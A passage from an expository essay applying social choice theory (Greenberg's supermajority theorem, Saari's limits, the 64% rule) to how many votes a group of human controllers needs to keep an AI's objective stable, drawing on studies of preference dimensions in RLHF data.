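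For quota rules, the condition reduces to Greenberg's inequality. A rule requiring three votes out of five has a Nakamura number of 3 and is stable in one dimension. A rule requiring four out of five has a Nakamura number of 5 and is stable in up to three dimensions, as in the table of quotas.

Martin and colleagues misstate this condition in their introduction, where they write that the core is non-empty if and only if the dimension is no greater than the Nakamura number. If that were right, the three partners with a quota of two, whose Nakamura number is 3, would have a stable objective in up to three dimensions. Their triangle shows that stability can fail in two dimensions, and the correct limit is one.

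The mistake may come from Nakamura's own theorem, which counts options on a list instead of dimensions. A list is safe if it has fewer options than the Nakamura number, so the longest safe list is one below that number, while the largest safe dimension is two below it. A space of d dimensions therefore needs the same quota as a list of d + 1 options, which is the number of corners of a d-dimensional simplex. For example, choosing among three constitutions and setting two adjustable weights both require more than two thirds of the votes. Greenberg derived the quota for finite lists from his theorem for convex sets.

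A veto player removes the limit on dimensions. On a compact set, a controller with continuous preferences always has a favourite objective, and if that controller has a veto, nobody can replace the favourite once it is in force. Without a veto player, the Nakamura number is at most n, so d can be at most n − 2. Any rule that guarantees stability in n − 1 or more dimensions must therefore give somebody a veto, even if the votes are unequal. But Strnad (1985), in *The structure of continuous-valued neutral monotonic social functions*, finds that a rule can always leave some option unbeaten without a veto player if there are more than d + 1 voters.

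A non-empty core means that a stable objective exists, but the controllers may still vote strategically before they reach it. Keiding and Peleg therefore look for a voting procedure that always has a combination of votes that no group of controllers could gain by changing together. They also require that the coalitions able to force any outcome they like under the procedure be exactly the winning coalitions. They prove that if the possible objectives form a disc or a ball, no committee without a veto player has such a procedure, however high its quota. Sets with corners, such as a triangle, can allow one, but only if the Nakamura number is at least 7. The smallest such case is a quota of six out of seven, whereas four out of five is enough for a stable objective to exist in two dimensions. Controllers who worry about groups voting strategically may therefore need a higher quota than Greenberg's.

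### The argument for near-unanimity

Crès and Tvede consider the high quota a limitation of Greenberg's approach, because with many dimensions, voters have to be almost unanimous to overturn the status quo. An AI's objective could have far more dimensions than a budget or a party programme, so the problem looks especially bad for parties who want to control an AI together. The argument that they need a quota close to unanimity has five premises:

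1. The possible objectives form a convex set, and the controllers can disagree about them in many independent directions.
2. The voting rule must have a non-empty core for every profile.
3. Controllers vote for any change from which they gain, however small the gain.
4. Votes are equal, and no controller has a special right of veto.
5. Controllers may propose any package of changes to the objective.

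Therefore, the quota must be close to unanimity.

The conclusion follows from the premises, since Greenberg's inequality puts the quota above d/(d+1) of the votes, and this share approaches 1 as d grows. The argument needs only the half of the theorem which says that a smaller quota can leave no stable outcome, and the example with camps at the corners proves that half. Doubts about whether controllers have convex preferences do not weaken the argument, because allowing other preferences only adds profiles that the rule must handle and may raise the required quota further.

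If d is at least n − 1, only unanimity satisfies the premises, and it gives every controller a veto. The fourth premise allows this because it rules out vetoes only when some controllers have one and others don't.

The camps of caution, speed, openness and privacy show where each premise enters. If they disagreed only about speed, 51 votes would be enough. With 75 votes, the core is empty because the camps are exactly equal and stand at four separate corners, which may be rare in practice, but the second premise requires the rule to cope with it. (For large electorates whose opinions are spread out in certain regular ways, Caplin and Nalebuff showed that 64% is enough in any number of dimensions.)

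Under the third premise, even a negligible gain decides a controller's vote. If the AI's objective is (0.3, 0.3, 0.01), reducing privacy from 0.01 to 0 cuts the distance to the caution camp's ideal point from 0.4244 to 0.4243, and the argument assumes that all 25 members of that camp will vote for the change. Under the fourth premise, any three camps have the same voting power as any other three, and none of the 100 controllers can protect a favourite objective alone.

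The fifth premise makes (0, 0, 0) unstable. If the controllers could change only one weight at a time, only the speed camp would support raising the weight on speed, and the same goes for openness and privacy. None of these proposals would get more than 25 votes. The three camps can replace (0, 0, 0) only with a package that raises all three weights at once, because each camp gains only if its own weight goes up.

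## How many dimensions an AI's objective has

The argument for near-unanimity assumes that controllers can disagree about an AI's objective in many independent directions, or dimensions. The number of dimensions depends on what the controllers vote on and how much of it they disagree about. A large model has billions of adjustable parameters, but this doesn't show that the number of dimensions is large, because controllers don't vote on parameters one by one.

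### What the dimensions could count

In the examples so far, the partners set each weight separately, so two weights made two dimensions. But if the AI maximises a weighted sum of several values, only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling every weight changes none of its choices. The controllers can therefore require the weights to add up to 1. Setting all but one weight then determines the last, so k values give k − 1 dimensions.

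*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives five examples of objectives in current AI training: helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy. Relative weights on these five values have four dimensions, so the quota must be above 80%. To see why 80 votes out of 100 are not enough, suppose that there are five camps of 20 voters, that each camp wants all the weight on a different value, and that the AI gives each value 0.2. The four camps that do not care about privacy can split its 0.2 equally among their own values, raising each to 0.25. This reduces their distance from their ideal points from 0.89 to 0.87, so the change gets 80 votes. The same move works against any other set of weights, as it does against any division of the AI's working time. With a quota of 81, the equal weights are stable.

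Controllers who cannot agree on one policy (a rule for what the AI does in each situation) could let a lottery choose among k policies. The probabilities add up to 1, so the set of possible lotteries has k − 1 dimensions. A lottery over ten constitutions therefore needs more than 90% of the votes, the same share as a direct vote on the ten. Allowing lotteries does not change the safe quota, as long as each controller judges a lottery by its average result.

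If n parties divide the AI's output among themselves, as in the previous section, they have n − 1 shares to set. Only unanimity guarantees stability, however many parties there are, because each new party adds a share to set as well as a vote.

Controllers could also choose everything the AI does. Suppose it can be in S situations, or *states*, and has A possible actions in each. We can describe its behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state, which gives S × A frequencies. These must add up to 1, and the AI must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions remove S dimensions and leave S(A − 1) if every state can be reached. The possible sets of frequencies form a convex set. If each controller assigns a fixed value to each action in each state, the total value is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so preferences are convex too and Greenberg's theorem applies.

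For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025) gives 32,000 tokens as the low end of the usual range of vocabulary sizes. With that vocabulary, even a model whose state was only the latest token would have an objective with about a billion dimensions (32,000 × 32,000).

| What the controllers choose | Dimensions | Example | Safe quota in the example |
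|---|---|---|---|
| Relative weights on k values | k − 1 | 5 values | above 80% |
| A lottery over k policies | k − 1 | 10 constitutions | above 90% |
| Shares of the output among n parties | n − 1 | 5 parties | all 5 votes |
| How often the AI takes each action in each state | S(A − 1) | 10 states, 3 actions | above 95.2% |
| Model parameters | billions | any large model | none follows from the count |

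Parameters are in the last row because people care about what an AI does, and their preferences over its parameters are not convex. Swapping two internal units of a neural network, along with their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged. Averaging the parameters of the original and swapped networks generally produces different behaviour, so a controller may like both versions but dislike the average. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) accordingly describes the decision spaces of preference-based training as high-dimensional and non-convex.

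Non-convex preferences cannot lower the quota that controllers need. But the argument from dimensions requires groups of controllers that want to move the parameters themselves in different directions, and no controller wants that, so a billion parameters are not evidence that controllers can disagree in a billion ways.

### Effective dimension

A direction raises the required quota only if controllers disagree about it. Suppose all of them have Euclidean preferences and the same ideal weight for privacy. Every coalition's hull then contains only objectives with that weight. If an objective has a different privacy weight, every controller would support changing it to the shared ideal without changing its other weights, so they can settle privacy at once and vote on the rest. The *effective dimension* is the dimension of the smallest flat space, such as a line or a plane, that contains all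 the ideal points.

Any n points lie in a flat space of at most n − 1 dimensions. Three partners whose AI has a billion weights are therefore still voting in a plane, and they need unanimity just as they would with two weights.

The effective dimension can also be far below n − 1. If 100 controllers must set a thousand weights, but their ideal points all lie on one line, 51 votes are enough for stable control.

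Real ideal points will rarely lie exactly on a line or plane. Suppose each is within 0.01 of a plane, and the quota is above two thirds. If we moved every ideal point to the nearest point of the plane, the core would contain some objective. Moving the ideal points back shifts each hull by at most 0.01, so every winning coalition's hull still passes within 0.01 of that objective. No winning coalition can therefore replace it with an objective more than 0.01 closer to every member's ideal point. The core may still be empty, but only because of gains this small, which matter only if controllers vote for every improvement, however slight.

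Controllers who choose a quota before they know their disagreements cannot calculate the effective dimension, so they need some evidence of how people disagree about AI.

### Impact space

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) represents the choice of a model as the choice of a point in a convex set. The paper belongs to *linear social choice*, which studies group decisions when each person's preferences are a weighted sum of the same features. The model repeatedly chooses between two options, each described by k features. For each choice, the first option's features minus the second's are multiplied by the amount by which the model's probability of picking the first exceeds one half. The model's *impact* is the average of these products over all the choices it faces.

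For example, suppose an AI faces two kinds of choice equally often. In one it gives either a fast or a careful answer, and in the other it either publishes a result or withholds it. If it answers fast 90% of the time and publishes 30% of the time, its impact is (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2 on speed and (0.3 − 0.5)/2 = −0.1 on openness. The impacts of all possible models fill a square from −0.25 to 0.25 in each direction.

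Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible impacts always form a convex set with flat sides, if we include the limiting cases in which the AI never varies its choice. Each person's benefit from a model is the weighted sum of its impacts, using that person's own weights. So a lottery over many models gives everybody the same expected benefit as a single model with the average impact, and only k dimensions matter, however many models the lottery includes.

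The paper's set is compact and convex, and preferences over it are continuous and convex, so it satisfies the conditions of Greenberg's theorem, though the paper does not discuss supermajorities. The set's dimension is at most the number of features. The table lists the four sets of human choices to which Wojtowicz and colleagues apply their method, and its last column shows the result of Greenberg's formula when the number of features is used as the dimension.

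| Dataset | What people chose between | Features | Share the quota must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | two patients who need a kidney | 5 | 83.3% |
| 412 Food Rescue | two recipients of donated food | 7 | 87.5% |
| Community Alignment | answers by a language model | 15 | 93.8% |
| Moral Machine | two groups of characters in a trolley problem | 20 | 95.2% |

These quotas are high, but the researchers chose the numbers of features, so the data are not evidence that people disagree in 5 or 20 ways. For Community Alignment, Wojtowicz and colleagues used a language model to convert each answer into a long list of numbers, then reduced the list to 15 features that people can interpret. They call this a convenience and do not claim that 15 dimensions would be enough in practice.

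One of their checks shows how much the number of dimensions depends on the description. They added the square of every feature, so that a patient's tenth year of waiting could count for more or less than the first. This doubles the kidney features from 5 to 10, which would raise the quota from 83.3% to 90.9%. The longer description predicted people's choices slightly better (89.1% correct, up from 87.8%). But it would hardly change what the AI should do, since an AI that followed the group's average preferences under the simpler description would lose only about 1% of the achievable benefit. In the other three datasets, the squares did not reliably improve predictions.

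In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on whether a feature counts for or against an option but disagreed about how much. In Moral Machine and Community Alignment, they often disagreed about the direction as well. Agreement on direction lowers the quota only a little. Suppose all controllers want a kidney programme to gain more years of life. For any given levels of the other four features, they all want as many years as possible, so they only need to vote on those four levels. The number of dimensions falls from five to four, and the quota from 83.3% to 80%. Agreement on the direction of the other features does not remove any more dimensions, because the controllers still differ over how much of one good to give up for another.

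### Ranks fitted to people's preferences

Developers usually train language models on annotators' choices between pairs of answers. A *reward model* learns from these choices to score answers as the annotators would. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), normally produces one reward model for everybody, so it has to combine the annotators' conflicting preferences into a single set of scores. Under ideal conditions, the reward model ranks answers as a Borda count would, by how often people prefer each one to a randomly chosen alternative (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*).

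Researchers who want to keep the disagreements often fit a *low-rank* model, in which each person's reward is a weighted sum of K shared scoring functions. K is the *rank*. If three functions predicted everyone's choices as well as thirty, that would suggest the disagreements have at most three dimensions.

Bose and colleagues fitted such a model to several datasets and tried ranks between 2 and 50, but they do not report which ranks worked best. On PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, they reported 71% correct predictions, against 62.5% for a single shared reward model. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues later found an error in the released code (*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, 2026). The code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answer could be identified by its brackets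 and quotation marks. When they corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model the method starts from. Eldagla and colleagues say that private correspondence with the LoRe team indicates the error also affected the published figures.

Other studies build in a low rank. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) assumes that preferences lie in a low-dimensional space and takes some of its data from language models that imitate users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses a benchmark whose 2,000 artificial users are mixtures of ten reward models. Since the ten weights add up to 1, these users can disagree in at most nine dimensions. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*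 (2025) extracts perpendicular directions of preference from real comparisons. However, principal component analysis divides any data into such directions, so their number does not show how many of them distinguish one person from another.

Eldagla and colleagues ran the most careful test. They divided each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. For 200 annotators from Community Alignment, they tried ranks of 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20, and at every rank their model predicted new choices about three percentage points better than the original reward model. Setting all personal deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is within the margin of error. Results on PRISM were similar. Personal weights also did not improve predictions for sixty new annotators, and made them worse when the model had only five comparisons to learn from.

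Taken literally, this would put the effective dimension at zero, and any quota would give stable control. But the model predicts only about 67% of choices in Community Alignment, and the rest could be noise or disagreement that it misses. Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method can find disagreement when it exists. When they added two groups with opposite preferences to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can thus detect strong disagreement along a simple direction, but the test does not rule out weaker preferences, or ones that the reward model represents differently. A lack of contentious questions does not explain the result either, because both datasets include prompts meant to bring out conflicts of values (*MixDPO*, 2026).

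This result seems hard to reconcile with the disagreement that Wojtowicz and colleagues found in Community Alignment. One possible explanation is that weights fitted to a few dozen choices per person will vary widely from person to person even if people agree. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the reliability of their estimates by randomly splitting each person's choices into two halves and using each half to estimate how much every person's participation changes the benefit to everybody else. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90 for kidney allocation, where people answered hundreds of questions, but at only 0.39 for Community Alignment and 0.08 for Moral Machine. Some of the apparent disagreement in those last two datasets may therefore be noise.

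Another problem is that small panels limit how many dimensions can be measured. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) measures the number of dimensions in human raters' disagreement with the *participation ratio*, the squared sum of the variances in all directions divided by the sum of the squared variances. Three directions with equal variance have a ratio of 3. The ratio cannot exceed the number of raters, so a panel of three can never show more than three dimensions, just as three ideal points never span more than a plane. The ratio also gives little weight to minor disagreements. With variances of 8, 1 and 1 it is about 1.5, but Greenberg's theorem counts all three directions.

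*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often express no real preference, especially on complex questions of value. If so, the rank of such data, whether high or low, is weak evidence of what people would want on reflection. None of these studies gives a number of dimensions that controllers could safely use to set a quota.

### When each objective adds to the cost

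If the rank were low, controllers would have only a few questions to settle. Nayebi argues that agreement becomes expensive as objectives multiply. In that model, N agents, both humans and AIs, consider M objectives. Each agent forms an expectation of how well each objective is met, on a scale from 0 to 1, and they exchange messages until their expectations very probably differ by no more than a small amount ε. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

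M N² log(1/ε)

bits. Twice as many objectives require twice the communication, and twice as many agents require four times as much. This holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should agree on a short list.

The result does not conflict with a low rank, because it concerns the worst case, in which settling one objective does not help with the next. If a hundred objectives were all mixtures of the same three, agents who agreed about the three would largely agree about the hundred. (This is an inference from the linearity of expectations, and Nayebi does not consider the case.)

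Nayebi's result does not support a high quota either. Nayebi's agents differ in what they expect and talk until they agree, whereas controllers who vote may agree about what an AI will do and still want different things from it. The amount of communication needed also keeps rising with every added objective, but the quota cannot exceed unanimity. Still, Nayebi's remedy would help voters too, since a list of five values leaves them only four dimensions.

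### When the stakes are high

The annotators in these studies had little stake in which answer they gave. None of the studies shows whether the controllers of a powerful AI would disagree in equally few directions, so the rest of this section is inference.

The rank would probably not stay low once the AI produces something that its controllers can divide, such as profits or computing time. Ten companies might have identical views on what makes a good answer, and a survey of their staff would find no disagreement. If they had to divide the AI's working time, they would still have nine independent shares to argue about and would need unanimity. Comparisons of answers cannot reveal this conflict, because nobody making them has to choose between their own share and somebody else's.

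Bargaining also gives the losing side a reason to raise new issues. When the partners voted on speed alone, the middle position was stable. But a partner who dislikes that position can offer another partner a change in openness in return for a vote on speed. If the partners disagree about openness, they are then bargaining in two dimensions, even if they had noticed only speed before.

Alliances would instead lower the effective dimension. If 100 controllers formed five blocs, and the members of each bloc shared an ideal point, the effective dimension would be at most four. High stakes could encourage such blocs, but could also break them up when members had to divide the gains.

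This uncertainty hardly matters for a few controllers, because even a few dimensions of disagreement make unanimity the only safe quota. With 10,000 controllers, however, a thousand dimensions require almost 2,500 more votes than three do, and the available evidence doesn't show whether the true number is closer to three or a thousand.

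## Stability that is guaranteed, possible or typical

The second premise of the argument for near-unanimity is that every profile must have a core, including unlikely profiles such as equal camps at the corners of a simplex. Controllers could instead accept a weaker condition. A core is *typical* if most profiles have one, and *robustly possible* if at least one profile has a core and would still have one after any small enough shift in the voters' preferences. Greenberg's theorem covers only guaranteed cores, so it doesn't establish how large a supermajority either weaker condition needs.

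A quota too small to guarantee a core can still allow one that survives small changes in the controllers' ideal points. Suppose six controllers set two weights with a quota of four. Greenberg's inequality requires a quota of five to guarantee a core, and with a quota of four the core is empty if two ideal points are at each corner of a triangle. But there is a core in an arrangement that Martin and colleagues describe, where five ideal points form a regular pentagon and the sixth is at its centre. A move away from the centre attracts only controllers whose ideal points are on one side of a line through the centre, and at most three corners of the pentagon are on any one side. The centre is therefore stable, and the sixth controller's ideal point stays stable if any of the six points move slightly.

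Under Euclidean preferences, an empty core also stays empty whenever the ideal points move only very slightly, because such a move cannot give the hulls of the winning coalitions a common point if they had none before. So neither the pentagon nor the triangle is an isolated case, and a rule can have many profiles both with and without a core.

### Plott's condition

With an odd number of voters and simple majority rule, a core in two or more dimensions exists only by coincidence. In 1967 the economist Charles Plott described the symmetry required. One voter's ideal point is at the stable option, and the other voters form pairs whose ideal points lie on opposite sides of that option, on a line through it.

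Suppose a fifth partner, E, with the ideal point (0.5, 0.5), joins the four at the corners of the square, and the quota is three. A at (0, 0) is opposite D at (1, 1), and B at (1, 0) is opposite C at (0, 1). A rival to the centre attracts only partners on one side of a line through the centre, so it gets at most one vote from each opposite pair, or two in total. Miller adds a theorem that Davis, DeGroot and Hinich proved in 1972: under Plott's condition, a majority prefers one objective to another exactly when it is closer to the central voter's ideal point. In this example, E's preferences therefore settle every vote, although E has only one of the five votes.

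Now suppose D comes to want slightly less openness and moves from (1, 1) to (1, 0.8). A, B and D all prefer (0.55, 0.44) to E's ideal point at the centre, so that point is no longer stable, and no other point is either. Any shift that takes D off the line through A and E, however small, has this effect. D can move along that line without disturbing the core, but only if it stays on the opposite side of E from A.

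Martin and colleagues collect the general results. For an odd number of voters in two or more dimensions, or an even number in three or more, the profiles with a core under simple majority rule have measure zero, so ideal points drawn at random from a smooth distribution would have a core with probability zero. The exception is an even number of voters in a plane, where a core is robustly possible, as the pentagon shows. Even then, the probability of a core falls quickly towards zero as the number of voters grows, so a core is not typical of large groups.

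### Where majority votes can lead

Without a core, the partners' votes can have a worse result than cycling. The table shows how far the AI's objective is from the ideal points of A, B and C after each of three majority votes.

| Objective in force | A, at (0, 0) | B, at (1, 0) | C, at (0, 1) | Who voted for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.75 | starting point |
| (0.33, 0) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.05 | A and B |
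| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | A and C |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.91 | B and C |

Each change benefits two of the partners, who vote for it, but all three end up further from their ideal points than when they started. A votes for the first two changes and loses the most.

Assuming Euclidean preferences, McKelvey proved in 1976 that without a core such chains can lead from any objective to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proves this for almost any two options under much weaker assumptions, namely that preferences are continuous and that no two voters have the same preferences in any small region. As in the table, the chain can end at an option that everybody considers worse than the start. A partner who decides which proposals come to a vote could therefore steer the AI almost anywhere, as long as they know what the others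 want and the others vote for the option they prefer each time, without looking ahead.

Miller uses *median lines* to explain how the chains work. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If the number of voters is odd and the AI's objective is on one side of a median line, the voters on the line or on the other side are a majority. They all prefer a point just short of the objective's mirror image across the line to the objective itself. The last vote in the table is an example, because the line through the ideal points of B and C is a median line and the mirror image of (0, 0) across it is (1, 1).

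Under Plott's condition, all median lines meet at one point, and moving the AI's objective to just short of its reflection across a median line brings it closer to that point. When the lines do not all meet, some of these moves lead outwards. An agenda-setter can use a series of them to take the objective as far from the middle as they like, and from far enough out, a majority will vote for any objective nearer the middle.

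How quickly this can happen depends on the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every median line. One vote can increase the objective's distance from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. If the median lines nearly meet at a point, the yolk is small and moving the objective far takes many votes, so Miller considers the claim that "anything can happen" overstated. Moving it far also requires jumps. Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem, which people often confuse with McKelvey's, concerns continuous paths. In two dimensions, such paths essentially stay within the hull of the ideal points. For example, B and C both gain from every small step from (0, 0) towards the line between their ideal points, but both lose if the objective goes past that line.

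A high quota does not prevent these journeys if it leaves the core empty. Saari and Asay (2010), in *Finessing a point*, credit Tataru with extending McKelvey's theorem to all quota rules. They add that the extremes it allows mostly do not occur in practice, perhaps because incumbents have an advantage. The theorem shows that a skilful agenda-setter could lead voters on these journeys, not that voters will make them on their own.

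### How many dimensions a quota can withstand

Raising the quota can make a core robust in many more dimensions. Schofield and McKelvey published limits on the number of dimensions, but Banks (1995), in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, showed that their proofs were wrong. According to Saari, they had calculated the dimension for a set of options other than the core. Saari then found the exact limits. With Euclidean preferences and a quota below unanimity, a core at some voter's ideal point is robustly possible if and only if

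d ≤ 2q − n.

A core that is not at any ideal point is robustly possible only up to one dimension fewer than the limit, or up to the limit itself if the quota is n − 1, so allowing such cores does not raise the limit on the number of dimensions.

The limit comes from counting voters on each side of a line. Suppose E's ideal point is the core in a plane, and no three ideal points lie on one line. Draw a line through E's ideal point and one other controller's. Turning the line very slightly puts that controller on whichever side we choose and moves nobody else across. Neither side may then have q controllers, because they could agree on a change, so each side had at most q − 2 before the turn. The two sides contain n − 2 controllers between them, which gives

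n − 2 ≤ 2(q − 2), or 2 ≤ 2q − n.

In d dimensions, the line becomes a *hyperplane*, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space, through the ideal points of E and d − 1 other controllers. A slight tilt can put all d − 1 of those points on either side, so each side can have at most q − d of the remaining n − d points. Therefore n − d ≤ 2(q − d), which simplifies to d ≤ 2q − n.

This count also explains why Plott's condition is so easily broken. With five partners and a quota of three, each side of the line can have at most one partner, but there are three to place. Plott's pairing puts one of the three exactly on the line, and even a tiny shift can move that partner off it.

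Saari's example of 35 voters and a quota of 30 shows how much guaranteed stability can differ from possible stability. The table combines his limits with Greenberg's.

| Dimensions | What a quota of 30 out of 35 achieves |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | every profile has a core |
| 6 to 25 | some profiles robustly have a core, others robustly have none |
| 26 | a robust core is possible, but not with Euclidean preferences |
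| 27 or more | no profile has a robust core |

The third row has an extra dimension because, under smooth preferences that are not Euclidean, the directions in which voters want to move can line up at one particular objective. If preferences change slightly, the directions still line up, but at a different objective. Under Euclidean preferences, the directions can line up in this way only if the voters' ideal points do, and a slight shift in those points ends the alignment.

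For 100 controllers with Euclidean preferences, the two limits are as follows.

| Quota | Core guaranteed up to | Core robustly possible up to |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 dimension | 2 dimensions |
| 67 | 2 | 34 |
| 76 | 3 | 52 |
| 91 | 10 | 82 |
| 99 | 98 | 98 |

If the controllers needed only the possibility of a robust core, the quota would have to be at least (n + d)/2. For 100 controllers and ten dimensions, that is 55 votes, compared with the 91 needed to guarantee a core. With a quota below 55, any core would depend on a coincidence like Plott's. Some profiles have a robust core once the quota reaches 55, but the formula does not give their number.

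### One issue for each defector

Saari connects the number 2q − n with an explanation of the papal two-thirds rule by Richard Kieckhefer, a historian of religion. Once two thirds of the cardinals have elected a pope, a rival starts with at most the remaining third and needs another third to win. The pope would have to mishandle enough issues to alienate half of his original supporters. (Eventually, Saari notes, one did.)

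The same arithmetic works for any quota. If q of n voters support the current choice, the opposition has n − q votes and needs 2q − n defectors to reach the quota. Saari supposes that each defector has independent views and changes sides only over a particular issue. A rival proposal then needs about as many separate issues as defectors, so the current choice can be stable when there are at most 2q − n issues. With 100 controllers and a quota of 67, the opponents of an AI's objective would need 34 defectors, which matches the dimension limit in the table.

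Saari calls this interpretation of the formula a crude measure. One issue can win over many voters if they share an opinion about it, which is why the core is empty in the camp examples in far fewer than 2q − n dimensions. The interpretation still describes a real danger for a joint charter. Saari compares the new issues to the inducements (or "bribes") that persuade members of Congress to abandon the status quo. Parties to an AI charter could similarly promise a particular change in the AI's behaviour to each controller whose vote they need.

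### A possible core may be very unlikely

For any share above one half and any number of dimensions, a core is robustly possible if there are enough voters. Saari gives an example with a quota of 50.01% and 100 dimensions. With half a million voters, the quota is 250,050 votes and 2q − n is exactly 100. He remarks that a city about the size of Minneapolis could have a stable choice under this rule with no more than a hundred issues.

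Saari stresses that his theorem proves only that robust examples exist, and he has to construct them by placing ideal points very evenly around the core.

The counting argument implies that one voter's ideal point can be a robust core only if every hyperplane through it and 99 other ideal points has exactly 249,950 of the remaining 499,900 voters on each side. If each of those voters were equally likely to be on either side, a single hyperplane would have about a 1 in 900 chance of splitting them equally, and an astronomical number of hyperplanes must do so. Such a core survives small shifts, but a city's opinions would hardly ever produce one by chance. This example is not a good reason to choose a quota of 50.01%, which guarantees a core in only one dimension.

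### Few controllers

With three, four or five controllers, the dimension limit for guaranteed stability equals the limit for possible stability at every quota between simple majority and unanimity. The smallest group for which the limits differ has six controllers and a quota of four, and they differ by only one dimension.

Suppose five controllers have a quota of four. The core is guaranteed to be non-empty in up to three dimensions. In four or more, it is empty unless all the ideal points lie in one three-dimensional flat space, which has probability zero if they are drawn at random from a smooth distribution.

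This is true because five such points are the corners of a four-dimensional simplex, even if the AI's objective has a thousand dimensions. The hull of each coalition of four is the *facet* of the simplex opposite the corner of the controller it leaves out. As in the camp examples, no point lies in all five facets, so the core is empty.

In those examples, we placed the camps at the corners to produce the worst case. Here the controllers' own ideal points form the simplex, wherever they are.

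The proof works for any number n of controllers with a quota of n − 1, provided the objective has at least n − 1 dimensions. Lower quotas also leave the core empty, because they allow smaller coalitions, whose hulls are smaller. A small group whose members disagree in n − 1 or more independent directions therefore needs unanimity even if it asks only for a core to be robustly possible, not guaranteed.

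Saari's limit can be slightly higher in larger groups when preferences are smooth and strictly convex but not Euclidean. It is still three dimensions for five controllers with a quota of four, but it rises from five dimensions to six for seven controllers with a quota of six.

Controllers with identical goals are a more practical exception. If two of the five always want the same objective, the effective dimension is at most three, and a quota of four again guarantees a core. Nearly identical goals would not guarantee one, but any coalition would gain only a little by changing the objective.

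In larger groups, the gap between guaranteed and possible stability can be wide. With 100 controllers and a quota of 67, some preference profiles are stable and others are not when the objective has between 2 and 34 dimensions. Whether a core typically exists in that range depends on how the controllers' opinions are distributed.

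## Large electorates and the 64% rule

Greenberg's quota protects against every possible arrangement of ideal points, so most electorates need a smaller majority. A large public may need a much smaller one, because the opinions of a million people often vary gradually instead of forming sharply separate camps.

### The deepest point

Under Euclidean preferences, only voters on one side of a plane through the current objective (a line in two dimensions) support a given change, and all of them support it if the change is small enough. The strongest possible opposition to an objective is therefore the largest share of voters on one side of any plane through it. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, call this share the objective's *score*. The *deepest point* is the objective with the lowest score, and an electorate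 has a non-empty core exactly when the quota is above that score.

Every point in the triangle of A, B and C has a score of two thirds. The lowest score is one half for the four partners at the corners of a square, and three fifths for the five controllers at the corners of a pentagon.

Statisticians use the deepest point as a median for data with several dimensions. Nagy, Schütt and Werner (2018), in *Data depth and floating body*, illustrate it with measurements of 47 stars. Four giant stars pull the average away from the main group, but they hardly affect the deepest point.

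Suppose a large public controls the partners' AI, and voters' ideal points are spread evenly over the whole square of speed and openness weights. The smallest share of voters on one side of a line through an objective is twice the objective's distance from the nearest vertical side of the square times its distance from the nearest horizontal side. The voters on the other side of that line could all gain from the same change to the objective.

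| Objective | Smallest share on one side of a line | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 50% |
| (0.45, 0.45) | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 32% | 68% |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 12.5% | 87.5% |

With a quota of 64%, this public could not agree to replace (0.45, 0.45), but it could agree to replace (0.4, 0.4).

The *centerpoint theorem* limits how high the lowest score can be. In d dimensions, every distribution of ideal points has a point such that every plane through it has at least 1/(d+1) of the voters on each side, counting those on the plane. At most d/(d+1) of the voters can gain from any move away from that point, which is the same figure as Greenberg's. Bernhard Neumann proved the theorem in two dimensions in 1945, more than thirty years before Greenberg's paper, and the argument from Helly's theorem proves it in any dimension. Greenberg's theorem goes further because it also covers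 convex preferences that do not depend on distance.

### The mean voter

Few organisations require majorities as large as Greenberg's. Crès and Ünver observe that constitutions and corporate charters rarely require more than 70%, although election platforms often cover dozens of issues. One explanation is that real opinions are far from the worst case. In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) showed that 64% is enough in any number of dimensions if voters meet two conditions, which they weakened in their 1991 paper.

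One condition is that, if we represent each voter by a point, then for any two options a plane must separate the voters who prefer one from those who prefer the other. Euclidean preferences satisfy this, since the plane halfway between two options separates their supporters. So do the preferences over AI models in Wojtowicz and colleagues' work, where a voter's point is their list of weights, and the weights for which two models are equally good form a plane.

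The other condition is on the *density* of voters, which is how closely their points are packed in each place. A density is *concave* if its value halfway between any two places is at least the average of its values at those places. It is *log-concave* if its logarithm is concave, which is a weaker requirement. An even spread over a convex set is concave, and the bell curve is log-concave. A density with two peaks and a valley between them is neither.

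If the density of voters' points is log-concave, at most 1 − 1/e of the voters (about 63.2%) can prefer any given alternative to the mean voter's favourite. The mean voter is the average of all voters' points and need not be a real person. With Euclidean preferences, the mean voter's favourite is the average ideal point.

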